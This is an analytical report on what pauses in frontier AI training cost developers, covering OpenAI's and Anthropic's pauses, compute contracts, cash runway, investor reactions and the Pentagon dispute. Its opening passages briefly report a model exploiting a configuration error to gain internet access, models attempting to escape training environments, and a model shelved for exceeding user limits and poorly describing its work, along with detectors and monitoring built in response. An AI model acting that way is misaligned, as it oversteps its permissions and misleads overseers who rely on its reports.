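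The September pause was wider and has also ended. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 23 October it disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the restart was safe.

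In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set and did not describe its work to them well enough. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and treats the earlier version as scrapped. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing an OpenAI document, describes the earlier version's release as postponed. Either way, customers waited about seven weeks and received a different model. OpenAI kept most of the value of the earlier training if GPT-6.2 built on the shelved version, but lost some of it if engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint.

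The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 was separate from the September pause. The model was held back because of how it behaved, so a company could have faced the same delay with its training systems running normally. Adding the seven weeks to the eleven-day pause would overstate the pause's effect.

Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning once engineers had built a system to detect and block attempts to escape the training environments. At the end of August, some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed a newer version of the detector. The company had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, when it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults and reinstated those only after fixing them.

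Anthropic's later delay postponed a training run rather than interrupting one. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would start at least six weeks late, so that the company could improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half that lead. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that he will extend the delay if progress on safety is too slow.

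### Costs and commercial results

Neither company has published what its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which combines the expense of stopping with the expense of improving security. Some of that expense will continue, because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference it monitors. On a fixed computing budget, that would leave about five-sixths for the inference itself. A government that made similar monitoring a condition of restarting would impose the same continuing expense, even if the pause had lasted only a day.

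The companies protected most of their income by continuing to sell the models they already had. OpenAI's customer-facing work continued in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and Anthropic's current models remained available during its delay, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Both companies could also release models that had already finished training. *Path to Astra* acknowledged delays to parts of Astra's development and release, but OpenAI began offering the model in early September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time, and *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* suggests that the model's training had probably ended well before the pause.

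This gap between training and release makes it hard to date the commercial effect of a pause. A pause in August may delay a product due in December, so the lost sales would not appear in the August accounts. The delayed model may also be better because of the extra work. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional tasks at a fraction of the cost. That result does not suggest that the pauses left OpenAI far behind, though the company chose which result to advertise.

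The pauses did not obviously hurt either company's standing with investors. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its public listing until the following year, but it did not attribute the postponement to the pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That rise is poor evidence of the delay's effect, since investors were also reacting to whatever else they learned that day, but it does count against the idea that any pause in training will frighten them.

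### Why an imposed pause could do more damage

The technical evidence from these episodes applies fairly well to government orders, because a checkpoint works the same way no matter who orders the pause. The commercial evidence is much weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to stop and when, and could make exceptions. Anthropic could delay its next model before pretraining began, but an official acting on a sudden warning may have to interrupt a run partway through or cut off a cluster that also serves customers.

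Companies also choose to pause when they think they can afford it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control. Anthropic kept the freedom to judge each case. A government could order a long pause even for a developer with three months' cash and one unfinished model. Such a developer would probably never volunteer for one, so the voluntary cases don't include its losses.

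Because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, each may have lost less ground to the other than it might have under an order that applied to it alone. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) predicted that the companies' release schedules would diverge, because Anthropic had just insisted that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been pausing some training too.

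A company that chooses to pause also decides when the pause ends and how to publicize it. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after the fact, and waited three weeks to disclose that the September pause had ended. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a sign of high standards and stressed that no incident had prompted it, as Lotz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Under an order like the one in June, customers and investors would hear at once that the government considered the company's technology dangerous. Managers would not know whether to hold the chips for a restart next week or rent them out for six months.

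An imposed pause could still be less disruptive in some cases. OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of their pauses rebuilding their security systems, and kept some work on hold until it met the new standards. If officials stopped a sound training run for two days, found that the warning was false and let it resume unchanged, the company would have no such security work to do. With a good checkpoint and the same chips still available, it might lose little more than the two days.

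## Computing bills that continue during a stoppage

A developer has to pay for most of its computing capacity even when the chips sit idle. Anthropic has enough cash to cover these bills through a long stoppage, but a small developer could run out of money before an order ends. A company that stays solvent can also suffer lasting damage if it gives up capacity to save money and can't get it back when the order ends.

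### What a developer still owes

Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, almost all of it for computing, in the version of its prospectus filed on 2 November 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $70 billion of this was due within twelve months. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total commitments to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

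In a stoppage of a few months, the bills due in the first year matter much more than Anthropic's total commitments. Those commitments are nearly seven times its cash, but that ratio overstates the company's fragility because about half the spending falls after 2030, and some of it runs to 2045.

Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay Amazon any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. Its contract with Google has a similar term. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes the draft prospectus, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference".

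A short pause might cost little under such a contract. The Amazon minimum averages about $30 million a day over ten years. If Anthropic used no computing for thirty days, it would fall about $900 million behind, less than 1 per cent of the total, and could make that up by using more later. It would have less time to catch up if the contract set yearly minimums.

Equipment leases give a company less flexibility, because rent is due each period regardless of what the company uses later. Anthropic owes Broadcom about $161.2 billion in rent under five-year leases. If all the equipment were in place at once, the rent would be about $88 million a day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the terms of each large contract.

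| Supplier | Amount | What Anthropic owes if it leaves the capacity idle |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Full rent, with no exit except on default |
| Google | About $121 billion | Any shortfall below the minimum |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Monthly fees until a notice period ends |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Any shortfall below the minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | The minimum, whatever it uses |
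| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Fees for capacity already delivered and accepted |

Borrowing adds to the fixed bills. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The new company will owe the debt but rely on Anthropic's rent to repay it.

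Anthropic can also cover some of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. These normally carry 9 per cent interest, but the rate rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would cost about $1.7 billion a year. An order that pushed revenue below the required level could raise Anthropic's costs long after the government withdrew the order.

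Idle chips use less electricity, but a company that arranges its own power still pays for generators and grid connections. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It would not recover that money by stopping its chips for a month.

A company that owns chips also records depreciation, which spreads their purchase price over their working life. Chips that cost $1 billion and last five years lose about $16 million in accounting value during a thirty-day pause. Depreciation uses no cash, so it counts towards the cost of idleness but does not affect how long the company's cash will last. Loan repayments do use cash, but adding them to depreciation when calculating the cost of idle chips would count the same chips twice.

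### Whether a government order excuses payment

Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which suspends a party's duties when an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from performing them. Some of these clauses list government orders among such events. A developer under an order to stop training could try to rely on one, but the other party would reply that the developer can still pay for the chips even though the order stops it from using them.

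Tom's Hardware lists ways Anthropic can end its computing contracts, and a government order to Anthropic is not one of them. Anthropic can leave the Amazon and Google contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. It can leave the Nscale contract mainly if capacity is late or unavailable. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to escape the bills during a stoppage, but it might if the contracts contain a force majeure clause. Such a clause usually suspends a duty without ending the contract, so it could apply even where Anthropic has no right to cancel.

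American courts faced a similar question during the Covid-19 pandemic, when tenants argued that public health orders excused their rent. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), an Illinois bankruptcy court partly excused the rent of a restaurant whose lease listed government orders as force majeure. The restaurant still owed at least a quarter of the rent because it could have used its kitchen for takeaway meals. In *Palm Springs Mile Associates v. Kirkland's Stores* (2020), a federal court in Florida rejected the argument because the retailer had not explained how the restrictions prevented it from paying.

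Under the Illinois court's reasoning, a developer would have a weak claim if it could use its paused training chips to serve customers, and a stronger one if officials had isolated the cluster and stopped all work there. Under the Florida court's reasoning, it would probably owe the full amount in either case, as long as it had the money.

Which company bears the cost could also depend on whom the order addresses, even if the effect on the AI model is the same. If officials tell a developer to stop training, the computing supplier is still providing what it promised and can bill as usual. If they tell the data centre's owner to cut the network links, the supplier may no longer be providing a usable service. The developer might then not have to pay for the missing days, and the supplier might need force majeure to defend itself against a claim for breach.

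### How a notice period can make the loss permanent

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is easier to leave, but this creates a different risk because SpaceX can leave too. In May, the companies agreed on a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic has since added capacity, and the price will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expects in December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Neither side can leave during initial periods that end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day rule applies again.

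Suppose an order with no end date makes all this capacity useless in April 2027. If Anthropic gives notice on the first day, it pays about $9.3 billion for another three months and then stops paying. If the order lasts nine months, giving notice saves about $18.6 billion. But if the government withdraws the order after sixty days, the notice has saved nothing, and Anthropic loses the capacity thirty days later unless SpaceX agrees to let it keep it.

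Anthropic's managers would have to decide whether to give notice without knowing how long the order would last. If they were certain that it would end within the 90-day notice period, they would have no reason to give notice, because they would owe the rent for those 90 days anyway. An order with a firm expiry date within the notice period would therefore do less damage than an open-ended order that lasted equally long. The June order against Anthropic's models had no expiry date.

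SpaceX could also give notice, because it might worry about getting paid or find a customer willing to pay more. If it gave notice ten days into a thirty-day order, Anthropic would lose the chips seventy days after the order ended. SpaceX would probably have little trouble finding another use for them. In October its finance chief said that, at current prices, new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. SpaceX could also use the chips to train its own Grok models.

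Some of Anthropic's other suppliers are also its rivals. The company warned investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Anthropic might lose the SpaceX capacity even without an order. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the company would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If SpaceX gave notice during a stoppage, it would be hard to prove that the order was the reason.

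Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that gave up a large cluster during a three-month order might therefore still be short of chips a year after the order ended.

Under a contract that neither side can cancel, Anthropic would keep paying Amazon during a stoppage but would still have the computing capacity afterwards. A government that wanted its order to be reversible could try to protect capacity under cancellable contracts too, by suspending notice periods until the order ended. Suppliers would object if this forced them to hold chips for a customer that could not pay.

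### Thirty days without training at Anthropic

The cost of idle chips depends on how many of them the company can put to other work:

Idle cost = daily cost × days × share of capacity that the company cannot reassign.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $108 million a day. In the first half of the year, training, research and internal use of Claude took at least 66 per cent of its computing budget, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. If that share still holds and an order stops all of this work for thirty days, the idle cost is at most

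$108 million × 30 × 0.66 = about $2.1 billion.

This overstates the cost of an order that stops only training, because employees could keep using Claude for their own work. It also assumes that the idle chips have no other use, which is wrong for a company with more customers than it can serve. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. It has an obvious reason to say so, because it is asking investors to pay for more chips, but it also took on $5 billion of costly short-term capacity in the third quarter, which supports the claim.

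Switching chips from training to serving customers also looks technically feasible. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool and has built software that spreads work across several makes of chip. During a pause, it could serve more customers or rent less short-term capacity. If the $5 billion covered only the third quarter, it came to about $54 million a day. Cutting that by a third for thirty days would save more than $500 million.

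But customers could not absorb everything. Serving them took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of the year. Moving all the training and research capacity across would more than triple the amount available to them, and demand is unlikely to grow that much in a month. The idle cost falls as Anthropic finds other uses for more of the paused chips:

| Share of the paused chips moved to other work | Share of all capacity left idle | Idle cost over 30 days |
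|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | $2.1 billion |
| Half | 33% | $1.1 billion |
| Nine-tenths | 7% | $0.2 billion |

Anthropic would therefore not necessarily lose all the value of its paused computing. It could end the month with more cash than it would have without the order, if the chips brought in extra revenue or replaced expensive rentals. Its next model would still be late, and to catch up it would have to take chips back from customers or buy extra capacity, so some of the cost might appear only after the order ended.

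Isolation removes most of this flexibility, because outside customers cannot reach the cluster. If officials isolated all the SpaceX capacity after it was fully delivered and also stopped the computation inside, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month for chips it could not use. If they allowed training to continue on the isolated chips, much less would be wasted. Officials who want to limit the financial damage should therefore combine the two measures only if the danger requires both.

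### Ninety days without service at Anthropic

An order that stops all service is a greater threat to a company's cash, because it cuts off income while most of the bills continue. The time until the money runs out is

survival time = cash ÷ (daily outgoings − remaining daily revenue).

The third-quarter revenue and operating loss reported by Financial Express imply operating expenses of about $17.5 billion. About $2 billion was a noncash charge for matching charitable donations. The remaining $15.5 billion comes to about $169 million a day, including the $108 million for computing. At that rate, with no revenue, Anthropic would spend about $15 billion in ninety days, and its September cash of $132 billion would last about 780 days.

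That estimate is too optimistic, because Anthropic's computing bill is rising. The $70 billion due over the following year averages $192 million a day. This figure replaces the $108 million in the calculation, because both include some of the same contracts. With $61 million a day for everything else, total spending comes to about $253 million a day. Ninety days without service would then cost almost $23 billion, or about 17 per cent of the cash.

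| Method | Daily outgoings | Survival time with $132 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter spending | $169 million | About 26 months |
| Commitments replace third-quarter computing costs | $253 million | About 17 months |
| Commitments added on top, which double-counts | $361 million | About 12 months |

Even seventeen months is a slight overestimate, because the bills rise again after the first year. The Tribune reports that about $447.5 billion of the commitments are due before December 2030. If Anthropic paid what remains of that after the first year in equal monthly amounts, its September cash would last about fifteen months without revenue.

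Anthropic (2026) reported that it has since received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its November stock market listing. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, several of which also supply its computing. With this money, it could last a little over two years, ignoring anything it has spent since September.

These figures probably overstate what Anthropic would spend. They include the fees it pays partners for selling Claude, most of which would stop if sales stopped. They may also include employees' pay in shares, which uses no cash. But Anthropic might have to refund customers and might find it harder to borrow.

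A ninety-day stoppage would not bankrupt Anthropic, but at the third-quarter rate it would cost the company about $16.6 billion in revenue. If the order allowed it, Anthropic could use the chips that normally serve customers for training. That would waste less of its computing spending and might produce a better model, but it would bring in no revenue to pay the company's bills during the stoppage.

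### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI also has very large computing plans, but it is harder to estimate how long it could survive a stoppage. It has filed for a stock market listing only confidentially, so there is no public schedule of its obligations like Anthropic's. CNA puts the cost of Stargate, OpenAI's main infrastructure project, at $500 billion and expects OpenAI to share it with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. That total is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $895.4 billion, which consists of Anthropic's own commitments.

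Sharing a project's cost with partners could protect OpenAI during a stoppage if the partners own the chips and bear the loss, but it would offer little protection if OpenAI had promised to rent the chips whatever happened. The project's headline cost does not show which arrangement applies.

In October, OpenAI told investors that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that rate, ninety days without service would cost it about $12 billion in sales. Estimating how long it could survive would also require knowing its cash balance and the bills due during those months.

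### A smaller developer with six months' cash

Anthropic's reserves make it a poor guide to how an order would affect most companies. Suppose a hypothetical developer has $180 million in cash. It spends $2 million a day, including $1.2 million under a take-or-pay computing contract, and earns $1 million a day from one model. In normal times its cash falls by $1 million a day, so it can truthfully tell investors that its money will last six months.

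If an order stops all service, the company's revenue falls to zero and the cash lasts only

$180 million ÷ $2 million = 90 days.

Each day offline uses as much of the company's reserves as two normal days. The damage continues after the order ends, especially if some customers have left. The two right-hand columns below show how long the remaining cash would last once service resumed.

| Length of stoppage | Cash left | If all revenue returns | If half of revenue returns |
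|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $120 million | 120 days | 80 days |
| 60 days | $60 million | 60 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | None | Insolvent without new money | Insolvent without new money |

Without the order, the company would have had enough cash after the first 30 days to last another 150. A one-month stoppage cuts this to 120 days even if every customer comes back, and to 80 days if half the revenue is lost.

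The managers could cut spending during the stoppage, but the computing contract limits how much they can save. If they spent $500,000 a day less from the start, the cash would last 120 days instead of 90. The whole cut would have to come from the $800,000 a day that they spend on everything except computing, including salaries, and would reduce that budget by more than 60 per cent.

A pause in training alone would be much less dangerous at first. Revenue would continue, so the cash would still last six months. But the company might have no other use for the idle chips, because a small developer may not have customers waiting for more capacity. If training normally took 70 per cent of its computing, a thirty-day pause would waste about $25 million, or 14 per cent of its cash. Anthropic's idle cost, also calculated as if it could reassign nothing, is $2.1 billion, or less than 2 per cent of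 its September cash.

The smaller company would also have a less finished model when its money ran out. If it had planned to complete the model in month five and raise funds in month six, a thirty-day pause would use up the month it had set aside to find investors.

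## How investors and lenders react to an order

The small developer in the previous section could survive ninety days without service, but only if its lenders took no action against it. Loan and investment contracts often give lenders and investors new rights when a company runs low on cash or misses a deadline, and those rights can cost the company money long after an order ends. Even if every customer has come back, investors may also pay less for a company because they expect the government to stop it again.

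### Contract terms that a stoppage can trigger

A loan covenant is a condition that the borrower must meet for as long as the loan lasts, such as holding a minimum amount of cash. Suppose the small developer borrowed $100 million of its $180 million and must always keep at least $60 million in the bank. It normally loses $1 million a day, so it would reach the minimum in 120 days. If an order stops all its service for 45 days, it loses $2 million a day and its cash falls to $90 million. Even if every customer returns at once, it reaches the minimum 30 days after the government withdraws the order. If its cash falls any further, the lender can demand repayment of the $100 million when the company has less than $60 million.

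Many lenders would rather keep the loan going, since a bankrupt borrower may repay only part of it. They might waive the breach in return for higher interest. Three extra percentage points would cost this developer $3 million a year until it repaid the loan. A company with several lenders may need all of them to agree, because many loans contain a cross-default clause, which treats a default on another loan as a default on this one.

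Some contracts also let a lender or buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the company's business. Delaware's Court of Chancery has interpreted such clauses narrowly in merger cases. In *In re IBP* (2001), it held that a short-term fall in earnings was not enough and that the harm should normally last for years. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), it let a buyer withdraw after the target's profits had collapsed for a year and regulatory failings had cut its value by about a fifth. By that standard, a thirty-day order that left most customers in place would probably not qualify. But a lender that has not yet paid out can cite the clause to withhold the money, and a company with forty days' cash cannot wait for a court to rule.

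Merger contracts often exclude industry-wide changes from their material adverse change clauses, unless those changes hit one company unusually hard. If a financing contract has the same exclusion, an order against one company is more likely to trigger the clause than an order that covers the whole industry.

Investors sometimes pay in stages, as the company reaches agreed milestones. Suppose they have promised the developer $150 million for 15 per cent of its shares if it finishes its model by the end of month five. A thirty-day pause makes the model late, so the investors can withdraw or ask for better terms. If the two sides agree on 20 per cent, the company still receives $150 million, so its cash balance doesn't reflect the damage. The founders and employees bear the loss, because they own five percentage points less of the company than they would have without the pause.

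A company about to sell shares to the public has less room for delay. It would have to disclose the order to investors and might have to postpone the sale until the order ended. American rules also limit how old the accounts in a prospectus can be. A company listing for the first time can generally use accounts to the end of September until mid-February, after which it needs audited accounts for the full year. If an order had delayed Anthropic's share sale of 18 November by ninety days, the company would have just missed that cut-off. It would also have had to sell at whatever price the market offered by then.

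Large developers can get some protection from their suppliers. The research institute Epoch AI describes about $15.2 billion in loans for data centres that Anthropic will use. Google has agreed to give conditional support if the data-centre company Fluidstack stops paying its rent, and Broadcom similarly backs the equipment financing. Because lenders can seek repayment from companies other than Anthropic, an order against Anthropic alone worries them less. Small developers rarely have backers of that size.

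### Pricing in the next order

Suppose a company produces cash C this year, its cash flow grows at a rate g, and investors require a return r that is higher than g. A standard formula values it at C ÷ (r − g). Now let λ be the number of orders that investors expect each year, and L the share of the company's value that each order destroys. Orders then reduce expected growth by λL a year, so the value becomes

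V = C ÷ (r − g + λL).

If C = 1, r − g = 5 per cent and L = 5 per cent, V is 20 when investors expect no orders. If an order leads them to expect one every five years, λ rises to 0.2 and V falls to 16.7, even though cash flow is back to normal. The company has lost about 17 per cent of its value, although each order destroys only 5 per cent, because investors now account for all the later orders they expect.

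Fast-growing companies are more exposed because more of their value lies in the distant future. When r − g is 2 per cent, the same change in λ cuts V by one-third, from 50 to 33.3.

A lower valuation costs the company no cash until it needs to raise money. If the company is worth 20, it must sell 10 per cent of itself to raise 2. If its valuation falls to 16.7, it must sell 12 per cent, and the buyers keep those shares even if the following years are calm.

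How far one order should raise λ depends on how much investors knew before. Suppose their earlier information is worth half an order in ten years, or 0.05 a year. A common statistical method, the gamma–Poisson model, has them add each new order to the count and each new year to the total. After a year with one order, they expect 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.14 a year. Without the order they would have expected 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.05. Using the same r − g and L as before, the gap in value closes slowly:

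| Quiet years since the order | λ with the order | λ without it | Shortfall in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136 | 0.045 | 8.0% |
| Five | 0.094 | 0.031 | 5.7% |
| Ten | 0.071 | 0.024 | 4.4% |

This company takes about seven and a half years to recover, if a shortfall of up to 5 per cent counts as recovery. Investors who had already seen many such orders would react less to another. Orders against AI companies are new, so each of the first few is likely to have a large effect.

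These figures show the direction and rough size of the effect. They are not suitable for valuing a real developer, because the formula assumes positive cash flow and steady growth forever, and many AI companies have neither.

Lenders calculate differently, because they receive only their interest if the company does well. To break even, a lender needs extra interest of about λ times the chance that an order causes a default times the share of the loan lost in a default. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the lender loses 60 per cent of the loan in a default. The extra interest is then 0.12 percentage points for a rich developer with a 1 per cent chance of defaulting after an order, and 6 points for a fragile one with a 50 per cent chance.

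### When an order could reassure investors

An order can also raise a company's value if investors were already worried about orders. If they had expected one every ten years, V would have been 18.2. Suppose the order then leads to a published safety test, a time limit on future stoppages and prompt court review. Investors may decide that a company that passes the test will seldom face an order, and if they halve λ to 0.05, V rises to 19.0. But a very strict test could slow growth enough to cancel the gain.

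Investors might also learn that an order does less harm than they feared. If λ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 but L falls from 5 to 2 per cent, V still rises slightly, from 18.2 to 18.5. The brief June directive may have partly reassured investors in this way, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing. But the Commerce Department set no general standard for future orders, so investors had little reason to lower λ.

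### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government is a better test of how much a signal alone can hurt a company. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude it from certain contracts and subcontracts.

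Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth called his decision final, although agencies had up to six months to phase Claude out. Neither man presented the measures as temporary, so the episode is not evidence of how investors behave after an order expires.

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is a useful case because the contracts at stake were small relative to the company's revenue. Anthropic's head of public-sector sales expected the company to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. He thought more than half a billion dollars was at risk across the public sector. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that its revenue had passed an annual rate of $47 billion. The Pentagon contracts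 were about 0.3 per cent of that, and all government work was about 1 per cent. Any loss of several billion dollars would have to come from companies that were free to keep using Claude but chose not to.

The government's lawyer conceded in court that Hegseth's announcement about contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). More than a hundred business customers still asked Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it, and law firms told government contractors to prepare alternatives.

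Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives gave sworn estimates of the damage:

| Source of the loss | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Work for the Pentagon alone | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk |
| Defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50 to 100 per cent of the revenue from them |
| All customers, allowing for how broadly each reads the ban | Multiple billions of dollars of 2026 revenue |
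| Negotiations with financial institutions | Deals worth about $180 million disrupted |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for one federal project | More than $100 million in expected revenue |

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, also said the damage could spread to the company's funding. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reprints much of his declaration. One major investor told him that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's other companies about their use of Claude, and another forwarded a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction". Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors and could not yet pay for its own computing. Rao argued that investors leave a company that is losing customers, and that more customers then avoid it because it seems unable to raise money. If this went on, he wrote, the harm would be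 "almost impossible to reverse".

Rao had reason to emphasize the harm, because he was testifying for a plaintiff that needed to prove it was serious. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reason to reassure customers, and four days before the lawsuit he publicly told them that the vast majority would be unaffected. Both statements can be true, because Rao's largest figure depended on customers reading the ban more broadly than Amodei said they should.

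### What the courts found

To win a temporary block on the measures, Anthropic had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that neither money nor a later ruling could repair. On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin found that it had. Three deals worth over $180 million had fallen apart just before closing, three government contractors had cancelled, and other customers had shortened or reduced their contracts. She wrote that the measures would "cripple" the company. Her injunction covered Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations, and it took effect on 2 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker. It restored the situation as it stood on 27 February but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

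The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the other designation and took a milder view of the damage. In its 8 April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called it "relatively contained" and mainly financial. They cited Amodei's reassurance to customers, and evidence that the dispute had won Anthropic public support and pushed its app to second place in an app store.

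Both courts treated the financial losses as irreparable because Anthropic could not recover them from the government, not because of their size or the time the company would need to outgrow them. A company can therefore suffer legally irreparable harm and still return to within 5 per cent of where it would otherwise have been.

The two cases then ended differently. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on the measures before her. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that she held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had good grounds to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed and had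 excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She thought the ruling would force contractors to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it. The designation stands for now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only one of the two cases to leave contractors that rely on Claude at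 legal risk.

### What investors paid for Anthropic

The collapse in funding that Rao feared did not happen. In May, less than three months after the designation, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was about thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, based on figures in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The dispute could still have cost it a few billion dollars of sales, since nobody knows how much it would otherwise have sold. Lin's injunction had already blocked the broadest measures before the May round, so Rao may have been right about what would have happened without the injunction.

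In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. They closed just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

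Most of this rise in value came from revenue growth, so the price investors paid per dollar of revenue is a better guide to their fears. The November rows below use third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Date | Valuation | Annual rate of revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November offer price | About $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
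| First day's close | About $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |

The June directive came between the dates in the first two rows, and the ratio did not fall. The comparison is rough. If revenue had reached an annual rate of $73 billion by mid-November, the ratio at the offer price would have been the same as in May. Investors may also have become more optimistic about AI's profits and more worried about the government at the same time.

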